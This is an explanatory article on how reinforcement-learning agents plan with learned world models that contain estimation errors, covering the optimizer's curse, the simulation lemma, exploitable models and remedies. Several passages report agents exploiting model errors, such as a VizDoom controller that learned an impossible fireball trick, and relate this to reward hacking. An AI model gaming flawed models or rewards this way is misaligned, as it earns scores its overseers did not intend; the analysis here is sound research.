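# Robustness to estimation error in learned models of an agent's environment

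## Learned models, their errors and the reference distribution

Robustness to estimation error is a decision-maker's ability to choose well when limited data have made its model partly wrong. The problem arises in statistics, operations research and above all reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to act from reward. Many of these agents compare plans before acting by using a world model, a learned predictor of what follows each action in each situation. The agent learns this model from a finite record of experience, so the model never matches the environment exactly. A plan can then look good simply because the model is wrong about it.

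Proposed responses to estimation error differ mainly in how the agent handles its uncertainty. It can plan using its best estimate or an average over the estimates that the data allow. It can judge every plan optimistically. It can also judge each plan by the worst distribution close to the estimate, or by the worst case over a set of hypotheses that may all be false. All of these approaches build on the same description of an environment and of the errors in a learned model of it.

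### Decision processes, policies and values

The standard description of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

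A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Rewards are at most 1, so values are at most 1/(1−γ). This bound is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one.

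Planning means finding the best policy for given transition probabilities and rewards. One method, value iteration, starts with any guess of each action's value in each state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the best continuation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so the method converges on the best policy when it uses the true transition probabilities P, but the agent does not have them.

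### From a record to a plan

With few states and actions, the agent can fit a model by counting. Its estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of past uses of action a in state s where the next state was s′.

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes to a destination, with reward 1 for a successful trip and 0 for a failure. It makes only one decision, so discounting doesn't matter. In past trips, route A succeeded 60 times out of 100 and route B succeeded 3 times out of 4. These frequencies give estimated success probabilities of 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B. Plug-in planning, which treats the estimated model as if it were the true one, picks B.

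Counting fails when the states are camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. Neural world models replace the table with a trained function. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts: an encoder compresses the observation into a short vector (the latent state), a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward predictor estimates the reward. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next input produces an imagined rollout, a trajectory generated without acting in the environment. Of two systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, PlaNet uses these rollouts to search over action sequences each time it chooses an action, while Dreamer uses them to train a policy. In both cases the agent looks for the highest expected discounted reward inside the model, and it may find plans that score well because of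 the model's errors (model exploitation).

One-step errors add up over the effective horizon. Chen and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gap between the estimated and true value of a fixed policy. It implies that if the model's error in the expected value of the next state is at most e everywhere, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most γe/(1−γ), or 99e when γ = 0.99.

The same analysis contains a more encouraging result for an agent that can draw samples from any state. For a fixed accuracy and horizon, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples the agent needs to evaluate a policy grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the number of entries in the table of transition probabilities under that policy is the square of the number of states. The agent can therefore estimate values well while much of the table is still inaccurate, and errors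 in the table matter for planning only to the extent that they shift the values.

### Three sources of error

The first source of error is a shortage of data. Estimation error, in the strict sense, is the gap this shortage causes between the learned model and the process that generated its data. If route B's true success rate is one half, four trips will still produce three or more successes with probability 5/16, or about 31%. With 100 trips, the probability of 60 or more successes is only about 3%.

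By Hoeffding's inequality, the true success probability for n independent trips is no more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) below the observed rate, with probability at least 1−δ. A separate bound, with the same margin and confidence, limits how far the true probability can be above the observed rate. At 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and the margin is 0.107 for route A and 0.536 for route B. The two estimates differ by 0.15, which is somewhat more than the margin for A and far less than the margin for B. The observed rate for B plus its margin exceeds 1, so at this confidence the bound from four trips does not rule out any success rate above the observed one.

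These margins are one-sided. Chen and colleagues give the two-sided version, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and would widen the margins to 0.122 and 0.612. A planner that needs only one bound can use the narrower margins. Chen and colleagues also point out that Hoeffding's inequality is often conservative, because it uses the range of the outcomes but not their variance.

The second source of error is a mismatch between the situations in the data and those a plan would lead to. Chen and colleagues discuss it for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record that it cannot add to. A plan may lead to situations in quite different proportions from those in the record, and the record may barely include some of them. Coverage is how well the data include the situations and actions that a given plan would involve. Only 4 of the 104 recorded trips used route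 B, so the record has good coverage of the plan to take route A but poor coverage of the plan to take route B. The four outcomes are still fair samples of what happens on route B, and more trips on it would improve the estimate.

A change in conditions is harder to correct for. If all 100 trips by A took place in a dry summer and the next one is in January, then 0.60 is a decent estimate of the summer rate, when the January rate is needed. The margin of 0.107 doesn't account for the difference between the two. Another thousand summer trips would shrink the margin without bringing the estimate any closer to the January rate.

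Misspecification, the third source, occurs when no model the agent can represent matches the environment, however much data it has. Suppose success on route A depends heavily on the hour of departure, but the agent's model holds a single number per route. With more trips, that number settles on an average over the recorded hours, which may be wrong for every particular hour. *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a proposal for planning from visual input, describes another case, in which a model that predicts a single future can make a plan fail when the real contents of a drawer differ from the prediction. A model of that form cannot represent a closed drawer that may hold a spoon or may be empty, no matter how many drawers are in its training data.

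### Chance, ignorance and confidence without data

Even a perfect model leaves the agent uncertain about what happens next. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) uses the common terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for the irreducible randomness of the environment and "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from limited data or imperfect learning. After a million trips on a route that fails four times in ten, the agent knows the failure rate almost exactly but still cannot predict whether the next trip will fail. The figure of 0.75 for route B describes only aleatoric uncertainty. It doesn't show how weak the evidence is, because it leaves out that the estimate is based on only four trips.

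An agent that keeps a table of counts can look up how many observations support each estimate, and it should, because the estimated probabilities alone don't show this. For a state and action that never occur in the data, the offline method of Chen and colleagues assigns equal probabilities to all next states, only so that they form a valid distribution. With two possible outcomes, an untried route would get a success probability of 0.5, the same as a route that succeeded 500 times in 1,000.

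A neural network keeps no such count. Ordinary training fits its weights to the recorded transitions and does not directly constrain its output for other inputs. The network still extrapolates a distribution for those inputs, which can be as sharp as any other. Such inputs need not look strange. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a state and an action can each be familiar even though the two never occurred together.

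Wen and colleagues also quantify the problem. The output layer of many current world models mixes a small fixed share of uniform probability into every prediction. In DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, the share is 1%. They interpret this share through subjective logic, a calculus that records how much evidence a belief rests on. Its measure of uncertainty is W/(W + S), where S is the amount of evidence and W is the weight of a prior, which they set to 2. A constant 1% then corresponds to 198 units of evidence behind every transition, including transitions that never occurred. A different W would change the 198, but the figure would still be the same for every transition. Applied to actual trip counts, the formula gives about 0.02 for route A, 0.33 for route B and 1 for a route with no trips.

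To test the consequence, they trained models in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and measured how reliably an uncertainty score ranked frames of it above familiar frames (0.5 is chance). The entropy of DreamerV3's predictions, a measure of their spread, scored 0.31, so the new room tended to register as *more* familiar than the rest of the maze. The result varies with the architecture, as the same measure scored 0.75 on a model called OC-STORM. The comparison comes from researchers who are proposing a rival measure.

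A common remedy is to train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Berger and colleagues note that agreement indicates accuracy only if the models have enough capacity to represent the environment. Misspecified models can all make the same mistake. For example, if five models each use a single success rate for route A, they would all learn the same average, and their agreement would not show that the success rate depends on the hour of departure.

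### Two distances between distributions

Some responses to model error require measuring how far one distribution is from another. An ambiguity set is the set of distributions the agent treats as possible. It usually contains every distribution whose distance from the estimate is at most a stated radius. Two measures of distance are especially common, and both are easy to compute when there are only two outcomes, success and failure. Let the probability of success be p under distribution P and q under distribution Q.

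Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. With two outcomes, success and failure, it is |p − q|, where p and q are the success rates under P and Q, so rates of 0.75 and 0.50 are 0.25 apart. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the expected rewards for a single step under P and Q cannot differ by more than this distance.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

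KL(P ‖ Q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

For p = 0.75 and q = 0.50, the KL divergence is 0.131. Exchanging the two rates gives 0.144, so the order matters and KL divergence is not strictly a distance. It is directly related to evidence. Three successes in four trips are 1.69 times as probable at a success rate of 0.75 as at 0.50, and 1.69 is e^(4 × 0.131). Seventy-five successes in a hundred trips would favour 0.75 by a factor of about 480,000.

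The two measures obey the inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL, where TV is the total variation distance. In the example, the left side is 0.125. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but KL divergence can be large even when the total variation distance is small. For example, if Q assigns failure a probability of zero and P assigns it 0.001, the total variation distance is 0.001 and KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite.

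### The true, the data and the reference distribution

The true distribution governs what happens when the agent acts. For the two routes, it consists of the unknown chances of success by route A and by route B on the day of the trip.

The data distribution determines which situations and actions enter the record. Chen and colleagues are right to keep it separate from the transition probabilities, because a record can be lopsided even when every outcome in it follows the true probabilities. Here the split is 100 trips to 4.

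The reference distribution is the estimate at the centre of the agent's ambiguity set. Here it gives success rates of 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B. It is also called the nominal distribution, which can cause confusion because Chen and colleagues, in their treatment of robust planning, use "nominal" for the transition probabilities of the process that generated the samples. The environment the agent eventually faces may differ from that process. The agent knows neither the process nor the environment exactly, so it centres its set on an empirical estimate.

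The reference distribution can therefore differ from the true one because the estimate does not match the process that generated the data, or because conditions have changed since. For route B, the estimation error could be large even if nothing on the road has changed. For route A, the estimate is based on 100 trips and is probably close to the rate at the time of those trips, though the rate may be different now.

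## Why a planner overestimates plans made in its own model

Plug-in planning picks route B because its estimated chance of arrival is 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the other route. The 0.75 is probably too high, partly because the record is short and partly because the planner chose B for its higher estimate. The highest of several estimates is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

### The optimizer's curse

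Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one, but the argument applies to any planner that chooses plans this way.

Suppose the planner has an estimate x(i) of the true value v(i) of each option i. Every estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average. Let c be the option with the highest estimate, which the planner chooses, and let b be the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line:

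x(c) − v(c) ≥ x(c) − v(b) ≥ x(b) − v(b)

The first inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right side averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased. So the left side, the planner's overestimate of its choice c, averages zero or more. The average is positive if errors sometimes raise another option's estimate above that of the best one.

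How large is the disappointment? Take n options that are all worth exactly 0, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Any positive winning estimate is then pure error. Smith and Winkler found that the winning estimate averages 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. These numbers are values of an integral that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out:

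E[highest of n] = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. For 100 options the integral is 2.51. The average grows slowly with n, since it can never exceed √(2 ln n), which is about 5.3 for a million options. But it keeps growing, so a planner that compares more options in the same model should overestimate the value of its chosen plan by more, on average.

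These figures assume independent errors, but estimates from a single world model are seldom independent. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner then picks an overestimated option. If the two estimates always err together, both are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Similarly, two plans that start with the same fifty steps share any errors the model makes there, so only errors in the steps where the plans differ can give one a false advantage over the other.

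Equal true values are also the worst case. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the planner usually picks it, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment figures they printed in 2006 were too small because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old column, in which the disappointment at Δ = 1 is 0.22 instead of 0.54. The corrected values are:

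| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Even at Δ = 2, where the planner chooses correctly 92% of the time, it overestimates the value of its choice by a fifth of a standard deviation.

When one route has a much shorter record than the other, the overestimate comes mainly from that route. Suppose both routes succeed 60% of the time, and treat A's estimate as exact, since 100 trips leave little noise in it. Four trips on B produce an estimate of 0.75 or 1 with probability 0.475, and the planner then chooses B. Its estimate for B in those cases averages 0.82, which is 0.22 too high. Otherwise it chooses A, whose estimate is correct.

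The planner's mistake causes disappointment but no loss in that example, because the routes are equally good. If B's true rate is instead 0.50, the planner chooses B with probability 5/16, and its estimate of B's rate in those cases averages 0.80. The disappointment is then 0.30 per trip, but the loss compared with taking A is only 0.10.

### How one-step errors grow over a plan

A plan with many steps can be overestimated even when the agent has no other plans to choose from. Suppose an agent must travel route B twice and gets its reward only if both trips succeed. If the true success rate is 0.50, the plan is worth 0.25. The plug-in value is the square of the estimated rate, which averages 0.3125 when the estimate comes from four recorded trips. The square is biased upward even though the estimated rate itself is unbiased. If one success out of two were enough, the bias would go the other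 way, and the plug-in value would average 0.6875 against a true value of 0.75.

A planner chooses an action at every step, so these overestimates add up. Suppose an agent has three equally good actions in every state, all leading to the same next state, and a model whose reward estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best plan in the model always takes the action with the most overestimated reward, which adds about 0.085 per step to the plan's estimated value. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, the model overestimates the plan's value by about 8.5.

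Those are averages under particular assumptions about the errors. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, gives a worst case without such assumptions. It compares the value of one fixed policy in two environments, here the true one and the model. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions for any state and action, let ρ be the largest error in a predicted reward, and write H for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, take as their starting point, with rewards between 0 and 1, the two values differ by at most

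ρH + dH(H−1)

The effect of reward errors therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, and that of transition errors roughly with its square. In a task with N steps and no discounting, an error in the first transition can affect the N−1 rewards that follow it, an error in the second can affect N−2, and so on. These effects add up to at most N(N−1)/2 times d, a bound that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive in *Dual-Frontier* for planning with learned models. At d = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 for a ten-step task whose total reward is at most 10, and 49.5 for a hundred-step task whose total reward is at most 100.

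In the discounted case, the usual proof works one step at a time. At any state, the value error is at most the reward error ρ, plus the harm from sending a share d of the probability to the wrong next states (at most γdH, since no state is worth more than H), plus γ times the largest value error anywhere. Calling that largest error D gives

D ≤ ρ + γdH + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma, because γH equals H−1.

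Lobel and Parr point out that this recursion counts some errors more than once. It lets the model misplace a further share d of the probability at every step, without limit, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much probability the two state distributions still have in common. Each step preserves at least a share 1−d of this overlap, so after t steps at least (1−d)ᵗ remains. With d = 0.01, at least 37% remains after 100 steps, where adding up the errors would leave nothing. With exact rewards, their bound on the value error is

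H − H/(1 + (H−1)d)

The difference matters most at long horizons. For d = 0.01:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is almost ten times the highest value any policy could have, so it rules nothing out. The new bound still allows large errors, but no general bound can improve on it, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches it. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, the agent has a probability d at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. If the second environment is the true one and the model omits the fall, an error of 1% per step gives a plan a value of 100 in the model when its true value is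 about 50.

The lemma covers every policy at once, so it also covers the one the planner chooses. Let π* be the best policy in the true environment and π̂ the best one in the model. Lobel and Parr split the planner's loss into the model's error about π*, the difference between the values of π* and π̂ in the model, and the model's error about π̂. In the model, π̂ has at least as high a value as π*, so the second part cannot add to the loss. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound on the value error. Zhu and colleagues show that the factor of two can be necessary. If two actions have true rewards of 0.2 and 0 and the model estimates both at 0.1, each estimate is off by 0.1, and a planner that picks the second action loses 0.2.

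### A tiny error can reverse a ranking

A bound on value error does not always determine which plan is better. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example of two actions. Action 0 succeeds with probability 1/2, both in reality and in the model. Action 1 succeeds with probability 1/2 − d/2 in reality but 1/2 + d/2 in the model. The total variation distance between the model and reality is therefore d for action 1 and zero for action 0. However small d is, a planner using the model will choose action 1, even though action 0 is more likely to succeed.

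A small estimation error can make the planner choose the worse of two nearly equal plans, but the loss shrinks with the error. If success has a reward of 1, choosing action 1 reduces the expected reward by d/2, which is 0.005 when d = 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues also construct the opposite case. The next state has two features, one that determines the reward and one that affects nothing. The model always predicts the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The true and modelled next states therefore never coincide, and the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, yet the model's estimate of every policy's value is exact. A driving model that got the colour of every passing car wrong would be a similar case. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to a plan's quality unless one compares it with the advantage at stake.

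A recommended plan is really better than the alternative if its predicted advantage exceeds the sum of the errors in the predictions for the two plans. The routes don't meet this condition, because the error margin for B alone is far larger than B's predicted advantage of 0.15.

### When a reversal must exist

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns reversed rankings into a definition. Let J(π) be the true value of policy π from the agent's starting states and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The true environment and the model are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies and a given reward function, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

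J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The definition adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which the two rankings come from two reward functions instead of two transition models. It requires only that such a pair exist. The earlier description of model exploitation is stronger because it requires the planner to end up with a plan whose value the model overestimates.

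The paper's central theorem shows that reversals are nearly unavoidable. It applies when there are finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. A model or environment is trivial on a set of policies if all of them have the same value in it, and the two are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. If neither the model nor the true environment is trivial and the two are not equivalent, they are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. An open subset here means a policy that sometimes takes every action in every state, together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it slightly.

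The proof uses small changes to the agent's action probabilities. If some small change raises the value in one environment and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it form the reversed pair. No such change exists at a given policy only if the gradients of the two values point the same way there or one of them is zero. If this holds throughout an open region, the agreement extends to all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The two environments then rank every pair of policies the same way, so they are equivalent, which contradicts the assumption that they are not.

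Equivalence is hard to satisfy even for a single choice among three routes. If the true success rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model's are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the model ranks the routes correctly. But an agent that takes the worst route with probability 0.45 and the best with probability 0.55 succeeds 53% of the time under both sets of rates, which is better than the true rate for the middle route but worse than the model's rate for it. To avoid every such reversal, the model's three rates would have to equal the true rates multiplied by a positive constant plus another constant, and a model fitted to limited data would satisfy that only by luck. Two routes leave more room for error, because any model that identifies the better route also ranks every mixture of the two correctly. The model with 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B is therefore exploitable only if B is in fact the worse route.

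The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to certain sets of sensible policies, such as all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, or all policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state, because both sets contain open subsets.

Finite sets of policies are different, and the paper describes its result for them more pessimistically than the mathematics warrants. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set one can nearly always find a second reward function that ranks the policies differently from the first without reversing any pair, for example by turning a strict preference into a tie. The paper shows that no such guarantee exists for transition models. Its counterexample is a task with two states and three policies, which earn the reward in both states, in one state and in neither. The three policies rank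 in the same order whatever the transitions are. The guarantee therefore fails because all models are equivalent in that task, and a planner choosing among those three policies would pick the best one whichever model it used. Whether a simple condition separates safe finite sets from unsafe ones remains an open question.

The distinction matters in practice because a planner that scores a few thousand candidate action sequences is comparing a finite set. A neural policy with fewer adjustable weights than there are independent action probabilities also covers only a lower-dimensional part of the full policy space, and that part contains no open subset of the space. Reversals may well occur in both cases, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

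### The safe horizon

Very small reversals hardly matter, so the same paper introduces a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if π is better than π′ by more than ε in one environment and worse by more than ε in the other. Lobel and Parr's bound then gives a horizon within which no such reversal can occur.

Suppose there is a reversal larger than ε. Its two gaps add up to more than 2ε. The same sum equals the model's error about one policy plus its error about the other, and each of these is at most the bound. A reversal larger than ε is therefore impossible as long as the bound is no greater than ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives

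H(ε, d) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)] / 2

If the tolerance is 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, a model error of 0.01 gives a square root of √400 = 20 and a safe horizon of (2 + 20)/2 = 11. An error of 0.0001, a hundredth as large, gives a square root of 200 and a safe horizon of 101, only about nine times as long. These horizons correspond to discount factors of about 0.909 and 0.990.

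A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, which makes the trade-off between model error and horizon look worse than it is. One unit of reward is 9% of the highest possible value at a horizon of 11 and 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance stayed at one eleventh of the highest possible value, the safe horizon for an error of d would be 1 + 0.1/d, which is 11 for an error of 0.01 and 1,001 for an error of 0.0001.

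The condition for a safe horizon only rules out pairs of policies that the model and the true environment rank in opposite orders, each by more than ε. The model can still assign a slightly higher value to the worse policy when the true difference is larger than ε. Each value error within the safe horizon is at most ε, so by the factor-of-two argument the planner can still lose up to 2ε.

The input d is harder to obtain than the formula suggests, because it is the largest error for any state and action, so one poorly covered action determines it for the whole model. Suppose the transitions in a longer task were estimated from records like those of the two routes, with the same two-sided margins. With a tolerance of 1, an error of 0.122 everywhere (100 trips per action) would give a safe horizon of 3.9 steps, and a single action with an error of 0.612 (four trips) would cut it to 2.3. These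 figures are as pessimistic as the margins used to compute them, but they explain why planning over shorter horizons is a common remedy when data are scarce.

The horizon formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. In the paper's worst case, a safe action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, and a risky one carries a probability d per step of losing all future reward. The model has the two actions swapped, so the planner picks the risky one. With d = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the safe policy is worth 11 and the risky one 10. At a horizon of 100, they are worth 100 and about 50.

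### Whether the planner finds the reversal

In most models, reversals are smaller than the bound allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports actual reversals for a few three-state models at an effective horizon of 10. In one exploitable pair, the transition models were 0.81 apart and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. In another, the models were closer, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. A third pair, 0.14 apart, ranked all the policies identically, although the bound allowed reversals of up to 5.58. The two exploitable pairs came from a computer search through random transition models, so they are little evidence of how often large reversals occur in learned models. They do show that the distance between two models is a weak predictor of the size of the reversal.

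A reversal can also exist where no planner would act on it. In the example with rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the model ranks a mixture of routes and the middle route in the wrong order, but the best plan in the model is still the right one, which is to take the best route every time. Reversals also occur close to the best plan, as the theorem requires. For example, one policy takes the best route 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time, and another takes the best route 97.5% of the time and the middle one otherwise. The first is truly better by 0.0015 but worse by 0.001 in the model, and these differences are too small to matter. More generally, if every policy in a set has a true value within some distance of the best, choosing any of them loses at most that distance. The paper accepts that small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

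So the theorem does not establish how large the reversals are or whether the optimizer encounters them. The optimizer's curse is a reason to expect that it often will. The planner ranks policies by a score that includes the estimation error, so it tends to favor policies whose value the model overestimates. The more policies it compares, the more extreme the errors it can reach.

The best-known early demonstration is in *World Models* by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018), which shares its title with the 2026 work by Zidan and colleagues. They used Take Cover, a task in VizDoom, a research platform built on the game Doom. The agent has to avoid fireballs that monsters shoot at it. Their world model had the usual encoder and a dynamics model that predicted a distribution over the next latent state and whether the agent would die in the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller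 entirely inside this model, then moved it to the real game.

The controller learned moves that worked only in the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes an agent that learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. The controller was given no information about the model's weaknesses. It learned to exploit this one because doing so raised the score it was optimizing.

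Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its sampled next states are. They trained a controller at each temperature and averaged its score over 100 runs of the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic, and its monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. The controller trained at this temperature usually got the perfect score of 2,100 inside the model, but in the real game it did worse than a policy that acted at random.

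At higher temperatures the model became harder to play, and the agent sometimes died in it for no visible reason. Controllers that did well under those conditions generally also did better in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, attributes this partly to the controller being less able to exploit the model's imperfections. This is plausible because a trick that depends on one exact prediction stops working when the prediction varies from run to run.

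Too much randomness was also harmful, because the controller then learned nothing useful. The best temperature was in between, and Ha and Schmidhuber tuned it. They could see which temperatures worked by testing in the real game, which an agent restricted to a fixed record cannot do. The added noise was not matched to where the model was wrong or by how much.

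## Planning on the best estimate or the posterior average

An agent that knows its model overestimates plans can stay neutral between optimism and pessimism by trying to estimate each plan's value accurately and taking the plan with the highest estimate. If its estimates are sound, deliberately raising or lowering them can only reduce the reward it should expect. A model learned from little data often doesn't support sound estimates, so neutral planners either limit how far ahead they plan with it or average over all the models that the data leave plausible.

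### Shorter horizons when data are few

Plug-in planning, which picks route B, is the simplest neutral rule. Programmers often run it with a shorter horizon than the task has, to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can also produce better plans. They distinguish the task's discount factor from a lower "guidance" factor that the planner uses. Lowering the guidance factor can't improve the plan when the model is perfect, but it can when the model is estimated.

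Their explanation is based on how many policies could be optimal. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not the transitions. At a guidance factor of 0, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so (barring ties) it chooses the same policy whatever the data are. As the factor rises, more policies become optimal for some possible set of transitions, and those that were already optimal for some set remain so. For example, a policy that is optimal at a factor of 0.5 is also optimal at 0.9 in a slower version of the same environment, where every action has an extra 89% chance of leaving the agent where it is. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal as the factor approaches 1, provided that the highest reward isn't available in every state.

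A short horizon therefore acts like regularization in statistics, which restricts a model so that it cannot fit the noise in a small sample. The planner has fewer policies to choose from, so it is less likely to choose one because of an estimation error.

Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss. Let n be the number of observations of each action in each state, H* the task's effective horizon, H the planner's, and N the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's horizon. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

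(H* − H) + 2H² √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1−δ. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and the second is the cost of estimation error. With 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.1 and N set to all 1,024 policies, the sum is smallest at a horizon of about 10 for 10,000 observations and about 98 for a million. The formula is too loose to set a horizon with, though. If the task's horizon is 100, the best guarantee from 10,000 observations is a loss of at most 95 out of a possible 100.

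The effect was much larger in their experiments. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65, which is an effective horizon of less than three steps. The agent could also find a good factor using only the recorded trajectories. It planned policies with a model fitted to two thirds of the data, then tested them on a second model fitted to the remaining third. This came close to the best fixed factor at every dataset size, although a model fitted to a small held-out set gives biased values.

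Short horizons work well in these random environments because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the consequences of a choice fade within a few steps. In a maze whose only reward is fifty steps away, a planner that looks three steps ahead won't find it, however accurate its model is. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied planners with accurate models and related the loss from a short horizon to the structure of the rewards and transitions. A shorter horizon also doesn't help with the choice between the two routes, because that choice has a single step and the estimate for route B is 0.75 at any horizon.

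### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can keep its imagined rollouts short and still account for distant rewards. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each rollout from a recorded state, run the model for a few steps and train a policy on the results. A value function, a second learned predictor, estimates the total reward after the last imagined step. Their first theoretical bound favoured not using the model at all. The theory supported short rollouts only after they measured how well the model predicted the results of new policies and included that measurement in the bound.

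On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a leading model-free method after 3 million. The model's predicted returns tended to be lower than the real ones, so there was little sign of model exploitation. But the agent kept collecting data with each new policy, so it had a chance to correct any model error that the policy had begun to exploit.

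The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents short rollouts from real states as the practical way to use an imperfect model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) argues against a fixed rollout length, because a model can be accurate in one region and poor in another. It proposes continuing each rollout until it leaves the region where the model is accurate enough.

### Averaging over models

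Unlike limiting the horizon, Bayesian planning accounts for the difference between 4 recorded trips and 100. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible model before it sees any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior once it has data. It then values a plan by averaging the plan's value over all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

For a success rate, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has the same effect as having already seen a successes and b failures. After s successes in n trips, the posterior mean of the success rate is

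(a + s) / (a + b + n)

| Prior | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plug-in) | 0.600 | 0.750 | B |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.598 | 0.667 | B |
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 15) | 0.542 | 0.333 | A |

The uniform prior adds two imaginary trips, one of them a success. These hardly matter next to 100 real trips, but they make up a third of the evidence on route B. The sceptical prior adds twenty imaginary trips with five successes, which outweigh B's four real ones. In both cases the estimate moves toward the prior, which statisticians call shrinkage, and it moves furthest where there are the fewest data.

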